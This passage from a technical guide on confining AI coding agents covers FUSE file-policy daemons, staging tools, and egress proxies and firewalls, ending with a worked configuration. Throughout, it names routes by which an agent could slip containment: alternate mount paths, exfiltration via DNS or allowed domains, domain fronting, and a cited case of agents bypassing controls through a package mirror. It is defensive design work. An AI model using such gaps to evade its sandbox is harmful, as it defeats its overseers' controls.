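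With passthrough, the daemon can enforce a policy only when the agent opens a file. After that, it cannot log individual writes, stage them, or stop them when a rule changes. According to the Linux kernel source, registering a file also stores the credentials of the process that registered it, which is another reason to check the caller first. Passthrough suits files that the agent opens only for reading, or files in a staged copy, because passthrough writes to an original would go straight to the project.

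Registering a file for passthrough also requires the broad `SYS_ADMIN` capability. The kernel developers require it partly because the kernel can keep a backing file open after the daemon has closed it. Inspection tools then don't show the file, and it doesn't count toward the limit on open files. Backing files that are themselves on FUSE could also create loops that prevent unmounting. A daemon outside the container can have this capability without giving the agent any privileges.

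### A daemon that crashes or hangs

If the daemon crashes, the mount becomes inaccessible and programs get errors, so the filesystem fails closed by default. The `auto_unmount` option changes this by removing the mount when the daemon ends. Debian calls the option dangerous because the directory may suddenly look empty, and a backup program could then treat the files as deleted and delete the backup too.

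An agent could draw the same conclusion and start rebuilding the project. The result is worse if the FUSE filesystem was mounted over its own backing directory, because unmounting exposes the original files without any rules. The remedy is to leave `auto_unmount` off and mount on an empty, read-only directory.

If the daemon hangs, every program that uses the mount blocks. Killing those programs may not help, because once a request has reached the daemon, the kernel only sends the daemon an interrupt, which it may ignore. A common cause of hangs is a daemon that opens a file through its own mount and so waits for itself. To avoid this, the daemon should reach the backing directory by a separate path.

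For other cases, Linux gives each FUSE connection a control directory that includes a count of waiting requests. If requests are waiting and nothing is happening, the daemon is stuck. Writing to the directory's `abort` file ends the connection and returns errors to all waiting programs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this method always works. A supervising program on the host can watch the count and abort stuck connections automatically, but it has to allow for requests that are waiting for a person to answer.

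### Where to mount the filesystem

Mounting is a privileged operation, so on an ordinary Linux system a small helper called `fusermount` runs as root and mounts FUSE filesystems for users. The user must have write access to the mount point, and the kernel ignores device files and privilege-raising programs on the mount.

Inside a container, FUSE's mount helper usually isn't enough. The container also needs access to `/dev/fuse` and typically the `SYS_ADMIN` capability, which Docker withholds by default. Granting `SYS_ADMIN` strengthens the file policy but weakens the container's isolation. If the agent becomes root in the same container, it may also be able to unmount the filesystem or kill the FUSE daemon.

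However, OKD's *Configuring /dev/fuse for unprivileged builds in pods* shows how an administrator can give an unprivileged group of containers access to only the `/dev/fuse` device. OKD is a distribution of the container manager Kubernetes. The document adds that some clusters may require further capabilities.

With Docker, it is better to run the FUSE daemon on the host and bind-mount only the resulting filesystem into the container. The container then needs neither `/dev/fuse` nor `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, and the agent cannot see the daemon's process. The FUSE filesystem must be mounted before the container starts, with `allow_other` enabled if the agent runs as another user. If the daemon crashes and restarts, the running container normally keeps the dead mount and has to be restarted too, which is inconvenient but safe.

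Turso, a database company, uses a similar order in its AgentFS tool. On Linux, AgentFS first sets up a FUSE overlay, then starts the agent in a sandbox with the overlay at the working directory. Writes to that directory go to a separate layer, and the sandbox blocks most writes elsewhere. The agent can still read everything, so the tool protects against damage but not leaks.

On recent kernels, a process without real root can mount a FUSE filesystem inside its own user namespace if it holds `SYS_ADMIN` there. This works well for a tool that starts directly on the host, but it often fails in Docker because the default system-call filter blocks the creation of new user namespaces. The tool should mount the filesystem first and then start the agent in another namespace, where the agent lacks the privilege to unmount it.

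With a microVM, the daemon can run in the guest or on the host. It is easy to install in the guest, where `SYS_ADMIN` gives no power over the host, but an agent with root in the guest can remove the filesystem. Running the daemon on the host avoids this. VirtioFS, a common way to share host files with a virtual machine, carries FUSE requests from the guest's kernel to a file server on the host. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a microVM for coding agents on macOS that mounts the host's files this way. Such a server could apply a policy to each request, but the policy should depend only on the path and operation, because the guest's kernel supplies the caller's identity and an agent that has taken over the guest can forge it.

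The agent must not have direct access to the backing directory. If the project is also visible at a second path, the agent can bypass every rule by using that path, because the daemon never receives those requests. A user can cause this by accident, for example by bind-mounting the whole home directory for convenience. The safest check is to list the mounts from inside the agent's environment and confirm that none of them exposes the backing directory. The staging area and the rule file should also be inaccessible to the agent.

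### Staging with BranchFS

A daemon that stages changes has to combine two sets of files into one view. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a FUSE filesystem in about 3,400 lines of Rust that does this for several agents at once. Wang and Zheng designed it for agents that try several solutions in parallel and keep the one that passes the tests.

Each agent works on a branch, which begins as an empty directory called the delta layer. The agent reads each file from the original project until it first modifies that file. BranchFS then copies the whole file into the delta layer and uses the copy for all later reads and writes, a method called copy-on-write. Copying a whole file is wasteful when the agent changes one record in a large database, but Wang and Zheng consider it acceptable for the small and medium-sized files that agents mostly edit.

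When an agent deletes a file, BranchFS stores a small file called a tombstone, which makes the deleted file appear absent. Merely removing the file from the delta layer would make the original visible again. To find a file, BranchFS checks the agent's branch, then each branch it descends from, then the original project, and stops at the first copy or tombstone.

Committing a branch applies its changes to its parent, which is either the project or another branch. BranchFS first carries out the deletions, then copies the modified files, and finally increments a counter on the parent. This invalidates all the other branches made from that parent, because their agents were working from a version that no longer exists. Programs that had mapped files from an invalidated branch into memory receive a signal that normally ends them. Aborting a branch discards its delta layer and affects neither the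 parent nor the other branches.

This first-commit-wins rule avoids merging, which BranchFS does not yet support. It suits five attempts to fix the same bug but not five agents with different tasks, because the first to commit would invalidate the work of the other four. BranchFS also blocks writes to the parent while branches exist, but a user can still edit the backing directory directly. Such an edit changes what every branch reads, except for files that the branch has already copied.

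All of a daemon's branches appear as directories in the same mount, so the agents need further separation. Wang and Zheng put each agent in its own mount namespace, where its branch is the only visible workspace.

BranchFS is designed for a program to commit changes after a successful test, through a command or a control file inside the filesystem. Someone who wants to review the changes first must block the agent's access to both. In YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' kernel filesystem, the agent cannot commit its own changes.

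Wang and Zheng list several gaps in BranchFS. A symbolic link with an absolute path outside the branch leads to the original file, so changes made through it are not staged. When BranchFS copies one name of a hard-linked file, that name is no longer linked to the others. Delta layers can't store special files such as sockets, and writes fail when the disk is full. BranchFS also ignores requests to force data onto the disk before a commit, so a power failure can lose staged work. Aborting a branch does not undo network requests already sent. The design also has no read rules, so secrets in the project must be protected by other means.

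### agentsh and gatefs

agentsh is an open-source tool that applies one set of rules to an agent's files, commands and network connections, using FUSE for part of the file rules. According to agentsh's *Secure Sandbox*, a file rule contains path patterns, the operations read, write, create or delete, and a decision. Besides allowing and denying, a rule can log an access, redirect it to another path, or turn a deletion into a move to a trash directory.

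agentsh's *Features* gives an example of a redirect in which files that the agent writes outside the workspace end up in a scratch directory inside it. The agent sees the write succeed and does not waste time on workarounds. This could also mislead it, since a later program may look for the file at the original path. Users can list and restore deleted files from the trash.

agentsh can also save checkpoints of the workspace, and it makes one automatically before commands such as `rm`, `mv` and `git reset`. This trigger depends on command names again, so a Python script that overwrites files may not cause one. Checkpoints skip files over 100 MB.

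agentsh applies the first rule that matches, and it puts rules that a user adds to a preset after the preset's own. A new rule that denies one file in the workspace therefore has no effect if the preset already allows the whole workspace. A separate function puts the user's rules first.

How much protection agentsh gives depends heavily on where it runs. Its *Setup & Integration* lists FUSE as available in privileged Docker containers, "maybe" in unprivileged ones, and unavailable under gVisor. On hosted services that don't provide `/dev/fuse`, such as Vercel and Cloudflare, other layers still restrict files but the trash is missing. Without a configured minimum, agentsh may silently fall back to a mode where it evaluates rules but the kernel enforces none of them. Its developers advise always setting one in production. Users can run `agentsh detect` in the environment to see which features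 work.

agentsh can replace the system's shell with a small program that applies its rules to each command. When the input doesn't come from a terminal, this program skips the rules and starts the real shell, to avoid corrupting binary data. Many harnesses run commands without a terminal, so users have to set `AGENTSH_SHIM_FORCE=1` to cover them.

gatefs is a smaller project that does only file control. A user starts a session, maps host directories into it and attaches the result somewhere as a FUSE mount. The user can then add rules while the agent is running. A `protect` rule blocks matching operations until the user approves them, an `allow` command approves a pending one, and a `bypass` rule lets matching operations through without a question.

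gatefs separates reading, writing and changing metadata. A bypass for writing does not cover metadata, so an operation that does both can still require approval. This handles cases like the truncation above, though it may also produce questions that users don't expect. Files without a protection rule are open, which is the opposite of the last line in the example policy. The rules exist only in memory and disappear when the session ends, so a script has to set them up each time.

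The project's example for a coding agent puts gatefs inside Bubblewrap, a tool that uses namespaces to build a restricted view of the system. This setup protects the user's own tools and configuration from changes, with narrow exceptions for directories where the agent keeps lock files. The developer says gatefs is experimental and is not a security boundary by itself.

Both tools are more useful today as sources of ideas than as a sole defence. The descriptions above come from their developers, and a list of features does not show that the enforcement has no gaps.

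### Alternatives to FUSE

FUSE is flexible because an ordinary program makes each decision. Other mechanisms are less flexible but simpler or faster.

| Mechanism | What it can decide | Rule changes while the agent runs | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE daemon | Each request that reaches it, by path, operation and caller | Yes, except for open files and cached data | If the daemon stages changes |
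| Landlock | Access to files and directory trees, by rules set in advance | Stricter only | None |
| OverlayFS | Nothing about access; it diverts writes to a second layer | Requires a new mount | All changes together |
| Sandlock | Landlock's file rules, plus selected system calls | Stricter only | All changes together |
| YoloFS | Each access, by path and operation | Yes, from the next access | Single commands or the whole session |

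Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself and every process it starts, without root. The kernel enforces the rules, so there is no daemon that could crash. A process can add restrictions later but never remove them, so loosening the rules requires restarting the agent. Landlock cannot prompt a person for approval or stage a change.

Its coverage also depends on the kernel version. agentsh's documentation lists basic file rules from Linux 5.13 but control over truncation only from 6.2. On kernels between those versions, a rule against writing does not stop a program from emptying a file.

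OverlayFS is built into the Linux kernel and combines a read-only layer with a writable one. Docker commonly uses it for a container's writable layer. OverlayFS resembles BranchFS with a single branch. Hempel and colleagues use OverlayFS to stage an agent's changes to the working directory. *Tracekit Box* also keeps an overlay of the workspace and saves the changes as a patch.

OverlayFS does not restrict reading. Zhong and colleagues add that renaming an original file usually copies its full contents. They also say that the writable layer mixes the effects of all commands, so undoing only the third of ten commands is impractical. Keeping a separate layer for each command would make it possible to undo individual commands, but file lookups slow down as layers accumulate.

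*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) mediates system calls instead of providing a filesystem. It uses Landlock for fixed file rules and seccomp notification for decisions at run time. In seccomp notification, the kernel suspends a selected system call and notifies a supervising program, which can refuse the call, let it continue or carry it out on the process's behalf. Sandlock needs neither root nor a mount.

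Unlike a plain seccomp filter, the supervisor can read the path a program passes. But if it approves the path and lets the call continue, the kernel reads the path from memory again, and another thread may have changed it. Wang and Zheng therefore leave path strings out of run-time decisions and rely on Landlock for path rules. FUSE avoids this race because the kernel has already copied the name when it sends the request to the daemon, though the daemon still has to open the backing file safely.

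Sandlock can also capture file changes. By default, its supervisor redirects writes into a separate directory and merges that directory with the original files when a program lists or reads them. It can instead use BranchFS, which avoids involving the supervisor in every file call. At the end, the user can commit the changes, discard them, keep them for inspection, or only preview them with a dry run.

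Sandlock fails closed in several places. For instance, it won't start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, because their version of Landlock lacks features Sandlock needs. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws and recommend a microVM for hostile workloads from different customers.

A dedicated kernel filesystem such as YoloFS can prompt for approval, stage changes and undo them without sending requests to a daemon. However, it adds new code to the kernel, where a bug can affect the whole machine, and YoloFS supports only two kernel versions. A FUSE daemon can be replaced or restarted like any other program, so it is easier to try out a policy with one.

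Landlock and FUSE also work well together. Landlock can permanently block paths the agent never needs, such as the user's SSH directory, while FUSE handles the project files that need questions or staging. The Landlock rules still hold if the FUSE daemon has a bug or someone misconfigures its mount.

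## Network rules for each agent

Neither the container nor the FUSE filesystem stops the malicious build script from sending the project's source code to an outsider, so the agent also needs egress rules. The agent runs on a private network with no direct route out, and a firewall rule tied to the agent covers gaps in that network. The only exit is a proxy, which accepts only destinations on an allowlist.

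### A private network with one exit

A new network namespace contains only a loopback interface, so programs inside it can connect only to one another. Docker's `--network=none` setting starts a container in this state. Most agents need some network access, at least to their model provider, so the namespace needs one controlled connection to the outside.

With Docker, the usual first step is to put the agent on an internal network, which has no route to the internet. A proxy runs in its own container and joins both this network and an ordinary one. The agent can then reach the internet only through the proxy.

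A Unix socket, a special file through which programs on one machine exchange data, can serve the same purpose. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that runs several coding agents side by side and uses such a socket on Linux. A small program inside the sandbox accepts requests on a local port and passes them through the socket to a proxy on the host.

Most programs find a proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but a program can ignore these variables, a child process can clear them, and software that opens connections directly may never read them. They therefore restrict nothing in a container with ordinary internet access. If the proxy is the only route out of the network namespace, a program that ignores the variables gets a connection error. Zhao tested this with ten attempts to send out a key, each through both the proxy and a direct connection. All ten attempts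 failed. With the network confinement switched off, all ten direct connections succeeded.

According to Docker, if a program doesn't use the variables, Docker Sandboxes routes its connections through a transparent proxy, which applies the same network policy and doesn't require the program to be configured for it.

### A firewall rule tied to the agent

An internal Docker network may still let a container reach services on the host, and a user may later attach the container to a second network. A firewall on the host can block both routes, and the agent cannot change it from inside the container. On Linux, the tool nftables can match traffic by the user who owns a connection or by the network interface it arrives on. The rules below restrict a user to one proxy:

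```
table inet agent {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority filter; policy accept;
    meta skuid 1001 ip daddr 10.201.0.1 tcp dport 3128 accept
    meta skuid 1001 reject
  }
}
```

User 1001 is the agent, and the proxy listens on port 3128 at 10.201.0.1. An `inet` table covers both IPv4 and IPv6, so the last rule also blocks the agent's IPv6 traffic. The rules stop applying if the agent switches to another user, so it must not have `sudo` or any similar program on the host.

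A firewall can match connections by user only if they were opened on the host. This often includes connections from rootless containers, because a helper program on the host opens them under the user running the container. A container on an ordinary Docker network instead sends packets through a virtual interface, and they arrive without a user ID. The firewall has to match these packets by interface, using one set of rules for packets addressed to the host and another for packets the host would forward.

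*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) uses both methods on a developer's laptop. A permanent nftables table stops the agent's user from reaching private networks, link-local addresses and the Tailscale network that connects the developer's personal devices. While an agent runs in a container, a second, temporary table limits its user to the proxy, as in the example above. For agents in a virtual machine, a table tied to the machine's network interface permits only address assignment, ping messages and the proxy's port, and the host forwards no traffic. If the temporary rules fail to load, the permanent table still protects internal services from the agent's user.

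Winninger's proxy has an address in one of the blocked private ranges, so the firewall needs a narrow exception. In nftables, a drop in one table is final even if another table accepts the packet, so the exception must come before the drop in the same chain of rules.

Winninger describes the code as a prototype and did not evaluate the network rules experimentally. The design is still a useful model because the host's kernel enforces the rules whatever the agent does inside its own namespaces.

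### The proxy and its allowlist

To open an encrypted connection through a proxy, a program sends a CONNECT request with a host name and port. The proxy checks the name against its allowlist, then either refuses the request or connects to the host and copies encrypted bytes in both directions. Winninger's proxy accepts only CONNECT requests to port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. Its allowlist contains package repositories, GitHub, Hugging Face and a few model providers.

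Such lists often use text patterns, which can match more than intended. A pattern should match the whole host name, because one that matches only part of it may also accept a domain that someone else owns.

The model provider has to be handled separately because almost every agent needs to reach it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, which grades coding agents on benchmark tasks and tries to prevent cheating. The agent's environment has at most two exits, both trusted containers on a private network. A relay forwards requests to the model provider, and an egress proxy handles the other sites on the task's allowlist. If a task needs no other sites, the proxy is absent.

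By default, the relay forwards only requests for model output. Providers' APIs also offer file storage, where one agent could leave data for another, and hosted tools such as web search. These tools run on the provider's machines, so their traffic bypasses the egress proxy. Even if someone takes control of the relay or proxy, additional firewall rules stop both from reaching the host or private address ranges.

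Houlamy and colleagues told the agents in their adversarial tests not to attack the relay or the proxy, and reviewed the code of both separately. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well these components resist attack.

Docker Sandboxes offers a simpler choice. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets:

- Open allows all outgoing traffic.
- Balanced blocks traffic by default but allows common development sites, including model providers, package managers and code hosts.
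- Locked Down blocks everything until the user allows it, including the model provider.

Users can add rules for all sandboxes or for one, and the rules take effect immediately. `sbx policy check network` shows whether the current policy would allow a destination. Kits, packages that configure a sandbox for a particular agent, may add their own rules, so the preset's name does not fully describe which destinations are allowed. `sbx policy ls` lists the actual rules. If an organisation manages the policy centrally, its rules replace the user's.

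Docker's default has become stricter. Docker's *Network policies* describes an early experimental version that, by default, allowed all public destinations and blocked only internal ones. That version also logged allowed and blocked hosts. A user building an allowlist can run the agent on typical work and use a log like this to see which hosts the agent needs.

### Addresses, host names and requests

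An egress rule can use only the information available where it applies.

| Level | What the rule can check | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Destination address, port and protocol | Different sites that share an address |
| Host name | The name the program gives when it connects | Different accounts, pages and uploads on the same host |
| Full request | Method, URL, headers and body | Permitted content and stolen data in an unfamiliar form |

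The kernel can enforce address rules without a proxy, which makes them fast and simple. But large hosting companies serve many customers from the same addresses. Wang and Zheng warn that a program allowed to connect to a model provider's address may also reach an attacker's service at the same address.

Host-name rules are more precise. HTTPS encrypts traffic with a protocol called TLS, but the program normally sends the server's name unencrypted in its first message. A firewall can read this name without decrypting the traffic. The hosting company Vercel uses the name to filter traffic from its sandboxes, according to its *Sandbox firewall*. Unencrypted HTTP does not use TLS, so Vercel's users have to allow it by address range.

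The encrypted request contains a second host name, which may differ from the visible one. If the servers accept the mismatch, the request can reach another site on the same infrastructure. This is called domain fronting, and Vercel's firewall does not prevent it by default. Vercel recommends allowing specific host names whose infrastructure serves no other sites. The firewall can also decrypt the request and replace the inner name with the allowed one. SplitBench's proxy rejects a connection if the name in the first TLS message points to a host other than the one requested, but it cannot read the name inside the encrypted request.

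Combining address rules with domain rules can undo the stricter rule. In Vercel's firewall, an allowed address range applies regardless of the domain rules, so a broad range lets the agent reach addresses that the domain list would exclude. Address exceptions should therefore list exact addresses.

### Decrypting requests at the proxy

To check a full HTTPS request, a proxy must decrypt it, which is called TLS termination. The proxy answers the agent in place of the real server and presents a certificate signed by the proxy's own certificate authority. The agent's environment must trust this authority, which consists of the proxy's signing key and the matching certificate. After checking the request, the proxy forwards it to the server over a separate encrypted connection.

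The proxy can then distinguish actions on the same host. In Zhao's example, a GitHub key works for one organisation's repositories but cannot publish a gist, GitHub's format for sharing snippets of text. The proxy converts each URL path to a standard form before comparing it with the rule, because the same path can be written in several ways. It also searches the URL's query and up to 64 KiB of the body for registered secrets and common key formats.

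Request rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, requests that match a path rule get special handling, such as an added key, but requests that match no rule still reach an allowed domain unchanged. To permit only certain paths, the user has to list those paths first and end with a rule that rejects everything else.

TLS termination also creates a risk, because anyone who obtains the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. The key should therefore stay outside the sandbox, and only the sandbox should trust the authority's certificate. Creating a new authority for each session limits the damage further. According to Winninger, NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox uses a temporary one.

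Some programs accept only particular certificates and fail behind a proxy that decrypts traffic. Docker's early version let users exempt hosts from decryption. The proxy still checked each exempted host's name and port, but it could no longer add keys or detect domain fronting.

The proxy can also read everything that TLS would otherwise hide, including passwords, source code and private messages. The proxy and its logs therefore need at least as much protection as those secrets. Winninger's network proxy leaves traffic encrypted for this reason, although a separate proxy reads the agent's exchanges with the model. Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains with rules that require it, which is a good compromise for most agents because many package sites need only a host-name check.

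### Name lookups and internal addresses

Before connecting to a host by name, a program normally asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for its address. That query can carry data out, because it travels to a server that the domain's owner may control. An agent can therefore still leak data through DNS when only its web traffic is blocked.

The agent should have no direct access to outside DNS servers. With a CONNECT proxy, the agent doesn't need to look up names, since the proxy does it after checking the allowlist. If other programs need DNS, a local resolver should answer only for allowed names. Docker Sandboxes has such a resolver. Vercel's setting for blocking all traffic also blocks DNS, but a policy that allows only address ranges leaves DNS unrestricted, even if all the ranges are private.

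OpenSandbox, a platform for running agents' code, connects the resolver to the firewall. Its DNS filter returns a "does not exist" response to queries for blocked names. When an allowed name resolves, the filter adds the resulting addresses to the firewall's allowed set for as long as the DNS answer is valid.

A domain's owner can also change its address after a check, so that an approved name leads somewhere else, which is called DNS rebinding. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock prevents this by resolving every allowed host name once at the start and accepting only those addresses afterwards. This rules out wildcards such as `*.example.com`, because Sandlock has to resolve each name in advance. A long-running agent may also lose access to a service that changes its addresses. A proxy can avoid this by resolving the name for each connection, checking the address, and connecting to it without a second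 lookup.

An allowed name can also resolve to an internal address, through an attack or a mistake. The proxy would then connect to a private service on the agent's behalf, perhaps one the agent could not reach itself. The proxy should reject loopback, private and link-local addresses after every lookup, even for names on the allowlist, as SplitBench's proxy does. The early version of Docker's proxy skipped this check for explicitly allowed hosts to save time, so those names could still lead to internal addresses. If the agent needs an internal service, the user should allow only its specific address and port.

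Cloud metadata services need their own blocking rule. Rented cloud machines can usually reach one at the link-local address 169.254.169.254. It provides configuration data and often temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account. Both the firewall and the proxy should refuse the whole link-local range, and no domain rule should override this. It also helps to run agents on machines whose accounts have no permissions that would be dangerous if stolen.

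### UDP, IPv6 and redirects

Ordinary egress proxies handle the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most web traffic, but they do not see the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which carries DNS and the newest version of HTTP. The simplest defence is to block UDP, as Docker Sandboxes does by default, since most web clients then fall back to TCP. According to Docker's *Policy concepts*, users who enable the experimental UDP support write separate rules for the two protocols, so allowing a host over TCP does not also allow it over UDP. Docker blocks ICMP, the protocol behind ping, altogether.

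Sandlock has to handle UDP and ICMP separately because Landlock, which enforces Sandlock's simplest TCP rules in the kernel, does not cover them. When a policy allows these protocols, Sandlock's supervisor checks each destination and performs the operation for the program.

A machine can have both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and a firewall that filters only IPv4 leaves IPv6 traffic unfiltered. Administrators should either disable IPv6 in the agent's network or apply every rule to both protocols. The list of internal addresses also needs IPv6 entries. Docker's early default blocked `::1`, `fc00::/7` and `fe80::/10`, the IPv6 counterparts of the loopback, private and link-local ranges.

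A redirect is a server's instruction to request a different URL. The proxy should return it to the agent's program, whose next request then goes through the allowlist. A tool that fetches pages for the agent from outside the sandbox must check every URL against the allowlist, including each redirect. Before following a redirect to another host, it must also remove any key it added to the request. Redirects are a common reason downloads fail, because many sites store large files under a separate host name that the allowlist must also include.

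### Telling agents apart

An agent that installs packages and one that answers customer e-mail need different allowlists. If they share a proxy, the proxy has to identify which agent sent each request. The identification must be based on something the agent does not control, because an agent can write any name in its requests.

On one machine, the simplest method is to give each agent its own user account and have the firewall send each account's traffic to a separate proxy port. This method cannot distinguish between agents that share an account. Containers and virtual machines can instead have separate networks, which also stop an agent with strict rules from sending requests through an agent with looser ones. Docker gives each sandbox its own network, but a rule added with `sbx policy allow` applies to all sandboxes unless the user names one with `--sandbox`.

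In Aegis OS, each sandbox has its own listening port on the proxy, which ties that port to one agent's identity. Zhao notes that this stops a process from posing as another agent by changing the request's headers. On Linux, however, agents can see the socket files that connect other sandboxes to the proxy, because they have read-only access to the host's file tree. Aegis OS therefore requires every connection to carry a random token that is different for each sandbox. An agent that finds another's socket cannot use that agent's permissions without its token.

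A remote proxy cannot identify agents by local ports. Vercel's firewall can forward requests to a proxy that the user runs, and it adds a signed token identifying the sandbox, project and team. The proxy should verify the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, and reject tokens issued for other proxies. Vercel's software for building such proxies accepts any sandbox in the same project by default, so if two agents share a project, the proxy also needs to check the sandbox's identity.

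### Keys the agent never holds

An agent can work with GitHub without holding the key that authenticates its requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how a proxy can supply the key instead. The user stores the key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. The sandbox receives only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, which is all a build script would find if it read the environment variables. When the agent sends a request to a domain linked to that key, the proxy puts the real key in the authentication header and forwards the request.

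Adding the key to an HTTPS request requires TLS termination. Docker forwards ordinary unencrypted HTTP requests without adding the key, which would otherwise cross the network in readable form. Docker's transparent proxy does not add keys either, so a program that ignores the proxy settings may reach an allowed service but fail to log in.

Stored service keys are available to all new sandboxes by default, and users can limit a key to one sandbox with `--sandbox`. Some options weaken the protection. For example, a kit can request that a real login token pass through to the sandbox, where any process may be able to read it.

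Docker's experimental custom secrets replace a placeholder with the real key anywhere in a request, including the body. This supports services that expect the key in an unusual place, but a service that stores or repeats the request could return the real key to the agent. Docker recommends the ordinary method wherever possible. Aegis OS refuses requests that contain a secret or its placeholder in the URL query or the body.

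Credential injection prevents an agent from copying a key but not from misusing it. Docker's built-in GitHub entry supplies the user's key to six domains, including `gist.github.com`. If the key has broad permissions, a misled agent could publish private code under the user's name. The user should issue a key with only the permissions the task requires, and the proxy can further restrict the key to certain HTTP methods and paths.

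Zhao tested ten ways of misusing a key or leaking secrets through allowed domains. Aegis OS blocked all ten, and all ten succeeded without its key restrictions and content scan. Zhao wrote the tests for these protections, so the results show that the protections work as designed but are little evidence of how well they handle attacks Zhao did not anticipate.

### What an allowed domain lets through

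Allowlisting a domain also permits any traffic to it that the proxy can't tell apart from the intended traffic. Allowing `github.com` for downloads exposes the agent to anything strangers have published there, including prompt injections. If the agent has a key with write access, it can also upload. Docker warns that agents could use such broad domains to send data out.

Wildcards can allow even more access. Docker's Balanced preset includes `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the domain of Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. Azure customers get host names under this domain, so the entry covers storage that belongs to anyone with an account, including an attacker. Listing only the storage hosts that a project uses would be much safer.

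A service may also reach hosts that the agent cannot. *Tracekit Box* warned about approved hosts that fetch addresses for their callers, and a package mirror does something similar when it downloads packages from public registries. Houlamy and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents bypassed network controls through flaws in a permitted package mirror. A mirror should therefore have its own egress rules and receive security updates promptly. Each agent should also have its own read-only credentials for the mirror, so that agents cannot leave messages for one another there.

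Request-level rules make it harder for an agent to leak data but do not prevent it. Allowing only GET requests, which normally read data, blocks most uploads, but an agent can still put information in the URL. An agent allowed to create GitHub issues can put source code in one. Zhao acknowledges that Aegis OS's scanner looks for recognisable keys and would miss ordinary source code or encoded data.

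Separating private data from network access avoids some of this problem. Vercel lets users change a sandbox's network policy while the sandbox is running, so an agent can download its dependencies and then lose all network access before it receives private data. If the agent read the data first, it could send the data out during a later download.

For tasks that need both private files and network access, Sandlock can divide the work into stages with different permissions. One stage can read private files but has no network access, and another can use the network but sees only what the first passes to it. Wang and Zheng point out that this limits what each stage can access but doesn't control what the data passed between them contains. If the first stage is misled, it can include secrets in its output, so a person or program has to check that output before the networked stage receives it.

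## One agent confined by all three layers: a worked configuration

The following configuration is an untested illustration. An agent has to fix a failing test in a Python project called `shop`, install a package that the fix needs, and propose the change on GitHub. *Tracekit Box* treats as typical a job that is almost the same. The agent needs network access, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and it can do harm through each.

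### The settings

The user's checkout of `shop` is the backing directory. A FUSE daemon on the host presents it at `/srv/agent-a/view`, and the container receives only this view. The harness runs inside the container, so the same rules apply to its built-in file tools as to the shell.

```
docker run --rm -it --name agent-a --user 1001:1001 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=1g \
  --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
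  --pids-limit=200 --memory=4g --cpus=2 \
  --network=agent-a-net --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://proxy-a:3128 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/agent-a/view,dst=/workspace \
  --mount type=volume,src=agent-a-home,dst=/home/agent \
  agent-image
```

The read-only system files, the empty capability list and the limit of 200 processes come from Winninger's container. `no-new-privileges` stops a program from gaining privileges that its parent process lacked. The `agent-a-home` volume holds installed packages and downloads, because the agent cannot write to the rest of the image. The internal network `agent-a-net` contains only the agent and its proxy. A host firewall rule drops anything the agent sends from this network to the host or other networks.

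The FUSE daemon applies the first row that matches a path:

| Path in the project | Reading | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| `.env*`, `*.pem`, `*.key`, `secrets/**` | Deny | Deny |
| `.git/hooks/**`, `.git/config` | Allow | Deny |
| `.vscode/**`, `.idea/**`, `.envrc`, `.claude/**`, `.codex/**` | Allow | Deny |
| `.github/workflows/**`, `Makefile`, `pyproject.toml` | Allow | Stage, with separate approval before merging |
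| `__pycache__` and `.pytest_cache` directories | Only the agent's own copies | Allow, in a scratch directory |
| Everything else, including source, tests and the rest of `.git` | Allow | Stage |

This job needs no new hooks or editor settings, so the daemon denies changes to them without asking. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found a similar rule in Codex, which keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only even inside a writable directory. Build files have to stay editable because adding a package changes `pyproject.toml`, so the daemon asks a person about changes to them. Zhao's Aegis OS does the same, even if the user has approved other changes in advance.

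The daemon discards the caches at the end of the session. Python can run a compiled file from `__pycache__` in place of the source, so if a cache reached the checkout, the host could run code that no reviewer had seen.

The proxy decrypts requests to these hosts and adds the keys, so the container holds none:

| Destination | Requests the proxy allows | Key it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider: `api.anthropic.com` | Requests for model output | The model key |
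| Package mirror: `packages.example.com` | Downloads of approved packages | A read-only key for this agent |
| Code host: `github.com`, `api.github.com` | Fetching from and pushing to `shop`; opening a pull request there | A key limited to `shop` |
| Everything else, including internal addresses, outside DNS servers and UDP | None | None |

The path of a push request names the repository but not the branch, so a rule on GitHub has to protect the main branch.

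### Eight actions

| Action | Deciding layer and result | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | FUSE allows the reads; the container limits memory and processes | Tests can run any code with the agent's access |
| Read a key | Container: the user's SSH directory is absent. FUSE: opening `.env` returns an error | Reading a key stored under an unexpected name or in git's history |
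| Edit a git hook | FUSE refuses | Putting harmful code in a source file that the user runs later |
| Delete the project | FUSE stages the deletions and the originals remain | Losing the agent's own unaccepted work |
| Install a package | Network: the proxy allows the download | The package's code can do whatever the agent can |
| Post to an unknown host | Network: the proxy refuses and there is no other route | Sending the same data to an allowed host |
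| Upload to an allowed host | Network: the proxy allows a push to `shop` and refuses other repositories | Pushing any file the agent can read |
| Read another agent's workspace | Container: the directory is absent | Reading anything the two agents share |

A rule for `.env` does not match the compressed old versions of committed files in Git's history, and this gap is easy to miss. If someone once committed `.env`, the agent can recover it from the history without opening the file itself. The owner should replace any key that was ever in the repository. *Tracekit Box* avoids the problem by leaving `.git` and recognised credential files out of the agent's workspace.

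Tests that load `.env` will fail under these rules. The user can give them dummy values, which is better than relaxing the rule for a test run, because the agent can change the code the tests run.

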